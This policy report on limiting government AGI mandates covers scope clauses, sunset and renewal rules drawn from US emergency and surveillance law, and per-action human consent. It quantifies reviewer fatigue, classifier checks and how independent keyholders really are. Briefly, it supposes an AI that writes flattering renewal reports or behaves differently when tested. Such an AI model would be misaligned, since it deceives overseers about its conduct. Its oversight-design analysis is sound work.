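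Still, a German mandate is far more specific than the American law of 2001, and the Act shows that a legislature can routinely require this much detail. O'Keefe has proposed a comparable list for government AI. Two parts of the German model would need to change for AI. A ceiling of 350 soldiers limits an operation because each soldier can do only so much, whereas a ceiling of 10,000 agents would allow twice the work if the next model ran twice as fast. The ceiling should therefore be set in actions or computing power. The Act also defines a deployment as one in which soldiers are involved in armed operations, so it might not apply if civilians in Germany ran an AI system that disabled servers abroad.

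### The theory of limited discretion

All these limits have a drawback, because the party carrying out a mandate usually knows more about the situation than the people who wrote it. Economists study this as a problem between a principal, who has the authority to decide, and an agent, who has the information but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström set out the problem in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek analyse a principal who cannot use payments to steer the agent's choices and can only fix a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks a favourite. Setting a scope limit is much like fixing that set.

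A simple model shows when a limit helps. Suppose each attack on a network calls for a response of strength θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The agent sees θ and the principal does not. If the response is a, the principal's loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent prefers a response of θ + b, where b is a fixed positive amount.

If the principal decides without the agent's information, the best choice is the average of θ, 1/2, and the expected loss is the variance of θ, 1/12. If the agent chooses freely, its response is always too strong by b, so the loss is b².

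Now suppose the principal sets a cap, c. The agent chooses θ + b as long as that is below the cap, which is the case when θ is less than c − b. For stronger attacks the agent chooses c. Adding the two parts gives an expected loss of

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The first term covers the attacks for which the cap makes no difference. The second is the integral of (c − θ)² over the rest, from θ = c − b to θ = 1. The derivative of L with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which equals zero at c = 1 − b. Substituting this into L gives b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³, or b² − (4/3)b³. The result holds for b up to 1/2. When b = 1/2, the cap is also 1/2 and applies to every attack, so the principal does no better by delegating than by deciding alone.

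| Arrangement | Expected loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal decides uninformed | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Agent has a free hand | b² | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Agent has a cap at 1 − b | b² − (4/3)b³ | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.075 |

When the bias is small, the cap makes little difference, and the agent's information is worth far more than control. At b = 0.4, an uncapped agent does worse than an uninformed decision, but a capped agent does slightly better than either.

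The best cap also blocks some actions that both sides want. When b is 0.2, the cap is 0.8, so the agent can't respond to the strongest fifth of attacks as strongly as both sides would prefer. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) makes this point about caps in general and explains that the principal keeps them anyway because an agent allowed to go higher would do so too often.

A short menu of permitted responses can work better than a cap if the principal knows which situations to expect. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example, restated here in this report's terms, in which θ is either 0.5 or 1 with equal probability and b is 0.1. If the principal permits only the responses 0.5 and 1, the agent picks the right one each time and the loss is zero. The best cap allows everything up to 1, so the agent chooses 0.6 for the weaker attacks and the expected loss is 0.005.

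Fixed limits help less if the principal has no idea how often each situation will arise. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares rules by their loss in the worst situation and proves that, on this measure, no fixed limit does better than full discretion when b is at most 1/2. The cap of 0.8, for example, has no effect on an attack that calls for a response below 0.6, so the loss there is still 0.04. The paper's best rule allows a default response, forbids the responses just above it, and sometimes also permits a higher range with random limits. By the paper's formula, this reduces the worst loss from 0.25 to about 0.17 when b is 0.5, but only from 0.040 to 0.039 when b is 0.2. A government would probably not randomize its defence mandate for the small gain at 0.2.

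Several of the model's assumptions fail for an AGI. The model assumes the agent has one known bias in one direction. A trained system could have several biases, which could vary with the situation and change between versions. He and colleagues relax this assumption a little, showing that their rule is still the best in the worst case when the principal knows only an upper bound on b. But even an upper bound would be hard to establish for a system that behaves differently when it suspects a test.

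The model also puts every response on one scale, but an AGI chooses among actions as different as reading a file and disabling a foreign server, and it may find actions that nobody has listed. An AGI's choices also interact. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* finds that when an agent makes two decisions, the principal can do better by constraining them jointly, and that the best joint constraint is not simply a cap on their sum. This theory is far from being able to handle two million decisions a day.

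The loss formula may be the most misleading part of the model because it makes harm grow smoothly with the size of the error, while wiping the only copy of some records is a sudden and permanent loss. If strong responses carry that risk, the right limit could be much stricter than 1 − b. The model also assumes that the agent obeys the limit perfectly and has a single principal, but the network mandate has three keyholders who may disagree about the right response.

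So the figures don't show how much freedom an AGI should have. But a limit can be worth having even though it sometimes blocks an action everyone wants, and that more general lesson does not depend on the exact formula.

### The network mandate, rewritten

The original mandate read "defend government networks against attack". With scope limits, it might read as follows:

1. Purpose: to detect, stop and repair unauthorized access to the computers listed in Annex A.
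2. Means: agents may read logs, install patches, block network addresses, disconnect a computer for up to 24 hours, and delete data that has a verified backup.
3. Targets: accounts, programs and network traffic that logged evidence links to unauthorized access.
4. Place: the computers in Annex A. Agents may not enter or change any other system.
5. Resources: at most 10,000 agents, 2 million actions a day, and 100 computers disconnected at once.
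6. Users: the duty officers of the network defence centre, whom Annex B lists by name.
7. Version: the model and tools in Annex C. Any change needs a new approval.

A real mandate would also need an expiry date, and the operators would have to translate the clauses into permissions that software can check.

The new text blocks the ways the old one was likely to expand. Agents can no longer enter an attacker's server, and they can defend a supplier's machines only if the keyholders add those machines to Annex A. A new model that can disable foreign servers needs a vote before anyone uses it. Clause 4 rules out all 20,000 daily actions on outside systems, and clause 2 prevents an agent from wiping a server that holds the only copy of some records. Up to 1.98 million actions a day still go ahead without individual approval.

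Some of those could do serious harm. Suppose an agent finds an intruder using a stolen password on the server that dispatches ambulances, and disconnects the server for six hours. The intruder is real, the server is in Annex A, and the agent has used a permitted method for less than the permitted time. The dispatchers have to work by telephone, and some patients wait too long. The agent has complied with all seven clauses, none of which covers the effect on people who depend on the server. The keyholders could exempt the ambulance server, but intruders could then stay on it for longer, and the keyholders would have to think of every such server in advance.

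The text also blocks some useful actions. Suppose an attacker copies the tax records of two million people to a rented machine abroad. An agent finds the machine's password in the attacker's software and could delete the copy within seconds, before anyone has read it. All three keyholders would probably agree to the deletion, but clause 4 forbids it, and by the time they had met and voted, the records might be somewhere else.

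The mandate could include an exception that lets agents enter outside systems to delete stolen government data, such as tax records. But the same exception would let an agent break into the computer of a journalist who had received a leaked document. The keyholders could tell the two cases apart if the exception required their approval each time, but they would have to answer quickly enough to protect the tax records.

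## Sunset clauses and renewal

The rewritten network mandate has seven clauses but no expiry date, so it would stay in force until someone withdrew it. A sunset clause would end it on a set date or event unless the keyholders renewed it. A legislature can usually repeal a law whenever it likes, so a sunset clause gives nobody a new power. It changes what happens if nobody acts, because the authorization then ends instead of continuing.

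In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law should expire after 19 years, which he reckoned to be the span of a generation. He wrote that later generations' power to repeal laws they disliked was "not an equivalent", because factions, bribery and the many checks on new legislation can keep a majority from getting its way.

The effect of a sunset clause depends largely on who can renew the authorization. Under affirmative renewal, an authorization lapses unless the keyholders vote to continue it. Some laws also set an expiry date but let the official who uses the power extend it by signing a notice, without anyone else's agreement.

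### INS v. Chadha and the two-thirds problem

American emergency law was meant to make emergency declarations expire and to let Congress end them easily. In 1973 a Senate special committee found that four outdated national emergencies were still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared for the banks in 1933, as Little recounts on the History Channel's website. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four. Under the Act, a declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it. The Act also let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in each chamber, without the president's signature.

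The Supreme Court removed that second safeguard in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The immigration service had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student from Kenya, to stay in the United States, but the House had used a clause in immigration law to cancel that decision by its own vote. The Court held that when Congress changes people's legal rights, both chambers must pass the measure and send it to the president to sign or veto. By the same reasoning, Congress could no longer end an emergency without sending the measure to the president. Soren Dayton told a House subcommittee that the ruling broke the system Congress had designed in the 1970s (Dayton 2023, *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system*).

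If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. Under affirmative renewal, the president would need 218 representatives and either 51 senators, or 50 and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. A majority in either chamber could let the emergency lapse.

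*Chadha* does not prohibit affirmative renewal. A chamber that declines to renew an emergency does not change anyone's rights by its own vote, because the end date is already in a law that both chambers passed and a president signed.

### Fifty years of national emergencies

A declaration under the 1976 Act gives the president access to standby powers in 137 provisions of law, according to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025). By February 2026 presidents had made 91 declarations, and more than half were still in effect, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court put the brakes on Trump* (2026). The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 emergencies.

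The oldest national emergency still in effect dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran. On 3 November 2026, Donald Trump extended it into its 48th year. The United States and Iran had been fighting that year, and the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) gives as one of its two reasons that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized".

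Some renewals look routine. *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, the Brennan Center for Justice's list of every declaration, includes a 2003 emergency that protected an Iraqi development fund. Barack Obama terminated its substantive provisions in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it again in May 2026. In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected Trump's claim that emergency powers allowed him to impose sweeping tariffs, but a month later he renewed the trade emergency he had declared to impose them. A second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and the next notice revived it.

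The length of these emergencies does not by itself prove that Congress wants them to end. Most of them support sanctions on foreign governments, armed groups or traffickers, and Goitein, a strong critic of emergency rule, accepts that Congress has largely gone along with this use. The votes on more disputed emergencies are better evidence of what Congress wants.

In March 2019 the House tried to override President Trump's veto and end the emergency he had declared to pay for a border wall. Fourteen Republicans joined the Democrats, but the attempt fell dozens of votes short of two thirds (Reints, 2019, *House Fails to Override Trump's Veto, Ensuring National Emergency Continues*). Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, through a joint resolution that President Biden signed.

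In 2025 the Senate voted four times to end emergencies that Trump had used to impose tariffs. The table shows three of these votes, with figures from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump’s Canada Tariffs* (2026), States Newsroom, and the Office of Sen. Tim Kaine's *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*.

| Senate vote to end an emergency | For and against | Votes short of two thirds |
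|---|---|---|
| Canada, April 2025 | 51–48 | 15 |
| Brazil, October 2025 | 52–48 | 15 |
| Canada, October 2025 | 50–46 | 14 |

The House, which had earlier blocked votes on all such measures, also voted to end the Canada emergency on 11 February 2026. Both chambers therefore had a majority against the emergency, but neither had enough votes to override a veto. Under affirmative renewal, any one of the Senate majorities in the table could have let that emergency lapse. But some senators might have voted differently, because a vote that a veto will cancel carries less political risk than one that takes effect.

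Members of both parties have tried to change the rule. In 2019 Senator Mike Lee introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Aftergood, *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*, 2019). Representative Andy Biggs proposed the same limit in *H.R. 125* (U.S. Congress, 2025). On 20 August 2026 Representatives Chip Roy and Steve Cohen introduced another version (Office of Rep. Chip Roy, *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026).

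The bill addresses some obvious ways to avoid a decision. According to Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act*, it would prohibit filibusters and let any member force a vote, so party leaders could not keep an approval resolution off the floor. After the first approval, an emergency would need a new law every year to continue. None of these bills has been enacted. One difficulty is that a president would have to sign a bill giving up the advantage, or Congress would need the same two-thirds majorities to override a veto.

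Presidents can try to restart the time limit on a power. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives them 60 days to use force without approval from Congress. On 10 July 2026, Trump notified Congress that hostilities with Iran had resumed three days earlier, and his administration treated the letter as opening a new 60-day window (Zengerle, 2026, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*). In 2025, when a 30-day limit on his control of the Washington, D.C., police was about to expire, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep control. Goitein points out that none of the 137 emergency provisions gives a president authority over that police force. A sunset clause therefore must define what counts as a new authorization and bar the user from relabelling the old one as new.

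### The Patriot Act and Section 702

Surveillance law is a better test of affirmative renewal because Congress itself has to pass each extension. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target.

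| Expiry | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| Patriot Act, 2005–06 | Made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and gave the other two new dates |
| Patriot Act, 2009–11 | Extended the remaining provisions several times, finally to June 2015 |
| Patriot Act, 2015 | Let them lapse on 1 June, then restored them the next day with a ban on bulk collection |
| Patriot Act, 2020 | Let them lapse in March and did not restore them |
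| Section 702, 2012 | Extended it for five years |
| Section 702, 2018 | Extended it for six years with limited changes |
| Section 702, 2024 | Extended it for two years with new rules for FBI searches |
| Section 702, 2026 | Passed two short extensions, then let it lapse on 12 June |

Congress removed most of the Patriot Act's sunset clauses when it first reviewed them. A legislature that can renew a temporary power can also make it permanent, and the deadline gave supporters of the powers an occasion to do so.

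Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records, kept its expiry date, but the renewals in 2010 and 2011 gave little protection. A secret court had accepted a reading of the section under which the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2011 many House members had not seen a classified paper that described the programme, so they could not take it into account when they voted on renewal.

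After the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme in June 2013, the next deadline, in June 2015, gave its opponents bargaining power. Even without a sunset clause, Congress could probably have banned bulk collection, but supporters of the programme could have blocked the ban by keeping it from a vote. If they had blocked every bill in June 2015, they would have lost all of section 215.

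The 2026 fight over Section 702 followed a similar course. After five-year and 18-month renewals failed in the House, Congress voted to extend the law to 30 April (Michigan Public (2026)). A three-year version then failed in the Senate, whose majority leader objected to an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency that House Republicans had added (Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026)). Hours before the deadline, Congress passed a 45-day extension, which the House approved 261 to 111 (WYSU (2026)). On 11 June the House rejected another extension. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) described expiry as almost certain, and the law then lapsed for the first time since 2008.

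Members were partly reacting to who would use the power. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for the law collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If the law had been open-ended, Pulte would have gained the power without a vote.

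The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. In 2024 an amendment to require one failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, as Proton, a privacy software company, notes. Opponents needed only a tie because the default was no warrant requirement. In 2026 supporters of a warrant had enough votes to block renewal altogether, so the default that mattered was expiry, which favored them.

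The deadlines may also have improved practice. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures for these searches into law in the 2024 renewal, but the fall began before then, so the law cannot explain all of it. The FBI had good reason to tighten its rules while Congress was deciding whether to renew.

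By November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to restore the law before the new Congress arrived, and the government also wanted it back. More than 25 civil society groups opposed adding it to the annual defence bill. Their objection applies to sunset clauses in general, because legislators who fold a renewal into a large bill they feel they must pass never have to decide on the renewal itself.

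### Whether reviews end programmes

Research on American states suggests that sunset reviews rarely abolish large agencies. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which set expiry dates for state agencies, and other states soon followed. A 1990 survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney in *Public Administration Review* found that 36 states had adopted such laws, but about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time, and most of the bodies they abolished were small.

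Texas has had a sunset system since 1977. A commission with its own staff studies each agency, usually every 12 years, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. The state has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred roughly 50 more. Most agencies survive, often with changes to their rules or management. In 2017 the lieutenant governor used the approaching expiry of several agencies, including the medical board, to force a special session on other legislation. A deadline can thus give bargaining power to people with unrelated demands, as it did with the digital currency ban in the Section 702 fight.

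Temporary security laws have a mixed record elsewhere. After the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, the British Parliament passed emergency terrorism powers that would expire after six months. It kept renewing or re-enacting them for a quarter of a century, until a permanent law replaced them. Canada set a five-year limit on two powers in its 2001 terrorism law, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning before a judge. In February 2007 its House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them. The opposition could block the extension because the government held only a minority of seats. Canada's Parliament brought the powers back in 2013.

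On this evidence, a sunset clause is more likely to change a programme than to end it. It works best when an outsider has prepared a review and the user of the power does not control the vote. Frequent votes alone are a weaker safeguard. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) called the repeated Section 702 extensions "a regular ritual for the Hill", and monthly votes on an AI mandate could easily become a ritual too.

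### Germany's Enabling Act

The best-known failure of a sunset clause began with coercion rather than habit. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament, the Reichstag, voted by 444 to 94 to let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, including laws that departed from the constitution. The government had arrested or driven out the communist deputies and some of the Social Democrats, and armed stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote.

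The Enabling Act would expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if a different government replaced the one in office. Laws made under it could not affect the institutions of the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the German states.

In July 1933 the government made the Nazi party the only legal party, and in February 1934 it abolished the Reichsrat, which the Enabling Act had protected. The Reichstag, by then a body of Nazi members and their guests, renewed the Act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

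Until 1943, the Enabling Act's expiry date worked as written, in that the Reichstag had to vote on renewal and did, but nobody who could refuse was left in the chamber. A shorter term might not have helped much. Other parties were banned less than four months after the Act passed, so even a six-month term would have ended with no opposition left to vote against renewal.

The fate of the Weimar republic shows that a broad grant of power must not include power over the people who decide on its renewal. It does not show that any such grant leads to dictatorship, because the republic was already in deep trouble before the Act. A mandate for an AGI should therefore forbid its operators from using the system to monitor the keyholders, influence their votes, choose their successors or control their budgets. Requiring all three keyholders to agree to a renewal also helps, because a government that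 captured two of them would still need the third.

### Setting a clock for an AGI

A calendar date limits human work fairly well because people do a roughly predictable amount in a year, but it is a poor measure of how much AI agents will do. If the network mandate allowed hard-to-reverse actions at the original pace of 200 a day, a one-year term would cover 73,000 actions and a 30-day term 6,000. Doubling the agents' speed would double both figures without any change to the mandate's text.

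| When the approval ends | All actions covered | Hard-to-reverse actions covered | Hard-to-reverse actions if agents work twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 730 million | 73,000 | 146,000 |
| After 30 days | 60 million | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| After 6,000 hard-to-reverse actions | 60 million | 6,000 | 6,000, reached in 15 days |

An expiry by count fixes that problem but creates two others. The operators could have an agent delete the contents of 1,000 servers with a single command and record one action. The count should therefore measure effects, such as the number of machines or accounts changed. The approval might also run out during a major attack, when the agents are busiest. Suppose the operators must warn the keyholders once the agents have used 4,800 of their 6,000 actions. At the normal pace the remaining 1,200 would last six days, but at ten times that pace they would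 last about 14 hours. The keyholders could set aside a small reserve of actions for attacks and require a vote soon after anyone uses it.

A mandate could also expire when a resource runs out. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, so Congress must regularly decide whether to keep paying for an army. Similarly, an AGI's mandate could end when the system has used a fixed amount of computing time. The company or agency that runs the data centre could measure this without relying on the agents' own records. However, each improvement in the model's efficiency would let it do more before the mandate expired.

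A change of model could also end the mandate. Under clause 7 of the rewritten mandate, the operators already need approval for a new version, but the rest of the mandate continues whether or not they get it. If a new model ended the whole mandate, the keyholders would have to reconsider every clause in light of what the new system can do. It makes sense to reserve this rule, like the version limit, for models with major new abilities.

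Mandates should also end after changes of personnel, perhaps 30 days after a new head of government or intelligence chief takes office. Writs of assistance expired six months after the king's death, and the reaction to Pulte's appointment suggests that legislators still care about who holds a power.

These limits cover different risks, so a mandate could use several and end when it reaches any one of them. For the network mandate, reasonable starting limits might be 30 days, 6,000 hard-to-reverse actions, or a major new model. After a few clean reviews, the keyholders could extend the 30-day term, but they should probably keep the other two limits, because a good record with one model is weaker evidence about the next.

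### What a renewal should rest on

A renewal vote is a weak check when legislators are poorly informed, as the 2011 renewal of section 215 showed. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, by the watchdog group POGO, proposes that each renewal of an emergency come with a report on the circumstances, expected duration and actions taken. For an AGI, the report would also need to cover new interpretations of the mandate, changes to the model and its tools, errors, and harm to people outside the programme.

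The case for renewal should also explain why a narrower mandate would not be enough. The government argues that over 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Legislators can see from this figure that officials use the programme a great deal, but not how much of the information officials would lose if the FBI needed a warrant to search for Americans.

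With 60 million actions in 30 days, nobody could read the whole log, but reviewers could check a random sample. If 60 of the 6,000 hard-to-reverse actions were improper, a random sample of about 300 of those 6,000 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only six were improper, reviewers would need to check about 2,400 for the same chance. Because random sampling is a poor way to find rare abuses, even though it finds common faults well, reviewers would also have to look specifically at actions against journalists, opposition politicians and the keyholders themselves.

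A harder problem arises if the AI writes the report. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, warns that a president's own AI systems might soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. The same system could then identify the danger, respond to it and write the case for renewing its own powers. Even without a plan to mislead anyone, a system that has learned to produce reports its operators like might leave out awkward details or describe every blocked address as an attack prevented.

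The keyholders should not depend on the operators or the system for their evidence. An audit office with its own staff could choose the sample, read the original logs and interview people affected by the agents' actions. The logs would have to be stored where the agents could not alter them. The auditors would probably need AI to sort through so many records. A model from another developer would be less likely to share the audited system's blind spots, though it might still share some. Named officials should sign the final report so that someone can answer for it if it turns out to be false.

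Secrecy will limit how much the keyholders can publish, but they can at least refuse to vote until they see the evidence. A promise to provide it after the vote is less reliable. As part of the deal for the 45-day extension in April, Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner asked the government to release the surveillance court's March order on Section 702 within 15 days. The order was still not public by early December.

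### Avoiding dangerous gaps

The main objection to sunset clauses is still the one Madison raised in his reply to Jefferson. He warned that if a government's authority ends unless someone acts, a delay or dispute could leave the country without a government. Officials now make a similar argument about surveillance. In November 2026, three of them told Congress that delay in restoring Section 702 would risk the lives of Americans at home and troops abroad.

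The lapse of Section 702 in June did not immediately stop surveillance, because Congress had planned for it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain valid until they expire. In March, the surveillance court had approved the programme for a year, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* calls the claim that surveillance would "go dark" in June a myth. Kia Hamadanchy, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told States Newsroom that Congress had written in a safety net for exactly this situation.

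Companies might have doubted whether they still had to hand over data, or worried that customers could sue them. The transition rules keep both that duty and the companies' legal protection in force. A court upheld similar wording in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired. When the last order runs out, the government will generally have to seek an individual court order for each target. Expiry would replace a standing authorization with per-action consent and leave a slower route for urgent cases.

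But a long wind-down can defeat the purpose of a deadline. Section 702 collection can continue for 278 days after the law's lapse. In that time, the network agents would take 55,600 hard-to-reverse actions under authority that nobody had voted to renew. An AGI mandate needs a much shorter wind-down with narrower powers. For example, the agents could keep reading logs, installing patches and maintaining existing blocks for seven days after expiry, but any hard-to-reverse action would need separate approval from the keyholders. The operators would use the time to hand essential work to people or simpler software.

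Short extensions can help when keyholders are close to agreement. A ten-day extension of the network mandate would cover 2,000 hard-to-reverse actions, so it should require a vote and add no new powers. The mandate could allow only one extension per term to prevent repeated extensions from replacing the review.

An executive may also claim that it never needed the expired authority. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley urged the administration to prepare, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap. A mandate for an AGI should state that no other general power permits the same work after expiry. A government could still ignore the text, which is one reason to make the system's access depend on a current approval.

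Finally, an attack could prevent the keyholders from meeting. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, if an armed attack or other emergency keeps Congress from convening, the 30-day clock starts when it next convenes (Office of Rep. Chip Roy). This would keep emergency powers from lapsing during a disaster, but it would also reward a government that kept the legislature from meeting. An AGI mandate with the same rule could continue indefinitely. A safer version would let designated deputies vote remotely and, if they could not be reached either, allow only the limited work of the wind-down period.

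## Consent for every action: volume, delay and routine approval

The main weakness of a standing authorization is that the keyholders approve actions they have never seen. Per-action consent addresses this directly, but somebody has to read every request, the agents have to wait for an answer, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them.

### How many reviewers it takes

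Suppose a review in the network example takes five minutes and a reviewer works eight hours without a break. Each reviewer can then handle 96 actions a day.

| Actions that need consent | Number a day | Reviewers for each keyholder | Reviewers for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 2,000,000 | 20,833 | 62,500 |
| Actions on outside systems | 20,000 | 208 | 625 |
| Hard-to-reverse actions | 200 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

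Reviewing every action would take 62,500 people, more than the 50,000 the government would need to do the agents' work by hand. Reviewing only the outside actions would take a medium-sized office, and reviewing only the hard-to-reverse ones would take a handful of people.

A government that insisted on reviewing every action would probably shorten the reviews instead of hiring 62,500 people. If each keyholder had 208 reviewers for all 2 million actions, a reviewer could spend three seconds on each action, and every action would still have three approvals on paper.

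Five minutes may also be too short. Deciding whether to disable a server abroad could require getting legal advice and reviewing the intelligence behind the request. If each review took an hour, the 200 hard-to-reverse actions would occupy 25 reviewers per keyholder, which a government could still afford.

Management researchers call the number of people one manager can supervise the span of control. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply the idea to AI and argue that it is crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the number to depend on the task, with closer control of sensitive work and irreversible actions. In the network example, reviewing every action requires about two reviewers per agent for each keyholder, while reviewing only the hard-to-reverse actions requires one reviewer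 for nearly 5,000 agents.

Requiring consent for each action also causes delay. The 200 hard-to-reverse actions come to about eight an hour around the clock, so each keyholder needs four or five people instead of two to cover nights and weekends. One reviewer can handle 12 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average of about 11 minutes from request to answer, including the review. If requests rise to 11 an hour, the average becomes about 32 minutes, even though the reviewer still has some spare time. If an attack raised requests to ten times the normal rate, 83 would arrive each hour and the queue would grow by 71 an hour until more reviewers came on duty. The three keyholders could review each request at the same time, but the agent would have to wait for the slowest.

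The harm from such a wait depends on the threat. If malicious software doubles the number of infected machines every five minutes, the number will have grown more than fourfold after 11 minutes and more than 80-fold after 32. By contrast, an attacker who has been quietly reading a ministry's email for a year will do little extra damage in half an hour.

### What people do with repeated requests

Programmers who use AI agents have already tried per-action consent on a large scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned of approval fatigue, in which users gradually stop reading the requests carefully.

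Users approved 93 percent of these requests, according to an early company figure reported by the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97 percent. A high approval rate proves little on its own, because most commands are harmless. Surveillance courts also approve most requests. But the same users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

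Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported in the same article. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused to approve it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

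The experiment is limited because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer whose company's data was at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing human approval with an automated check. Still, low stakes alone do not easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent within sessions, since the stakes did not change.

The automated check is a classifier, an AI model that labels commands as safe or risky. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had let through.

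The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If they had been as good at spotting these as the rest, they would have refused about 16, so they apparently did worse on the commands that the classifier also found hard. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 percent), only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

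Many users also stop giving per-action consent and replace it with a standing authorization, usually without an expiry date. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off.

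Users seem to rely less on per-action consent as they gain experience. Anthropic's research found that new users let Claude Code work without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for at least 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Yet Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users.

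According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's researchers concluded that regulators should not require human approval for every action, because this would add friction without making people safer. The evidence supports this conclusion for routine programming. It is weaker for government work that nobody can undo, because interrupting a system cannot restore the only copy of a record once it is lost. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems that customers rely on.

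Keyholders' reviewers would have some advantages over programmers, since reviewing would be their job and they would have no project of their own to finish. But they would see far more requests than most programmers do. A reviewer who reads 96 a day would pass the 50-request mark just over halfway through the day.

### When three keyholders check the same action

Joint consent should help with tired reviewers, because one of them may notice what the others miss. Suppose each of three keyholders spots a bad action with probability p, any one of them can veto it, and their chances are independent. All three miss it with probability (1 − p)³, so the chance of stopping it is

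1 − (1 − p)³.

If three keyholders each independently spot half of bad actions, together they stop 87.5 percent. If fatigue cuts each keyholder's rate to 10 percent, they stop 27 percent. At the 5 percent that Anthropic measured late in sessions, they would stop 14 percent.

The result also depends heavily on independence. Suppose the keyholders all read the same AI-written summary of each request. If it makes a bad action look routine, all three will probably approve it. A simple way to represent this is to assume that they make one shared judgement in a fraction r of cases and independent judgements in the rest. The chance of stopping a bad action is then

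rp + (1 − r)[1 − (1 − p)³].

As r rises to 1, this falls to p, and the second and third keyholders add nothing.

| Chance that one keyholder spots a bad action | Independent judgements | Shared judgement in half of cases | Always a shared judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 68.8% | 50% |
| 13.6% | 35.5% | 24.6% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 18.6% | 10% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 5% |

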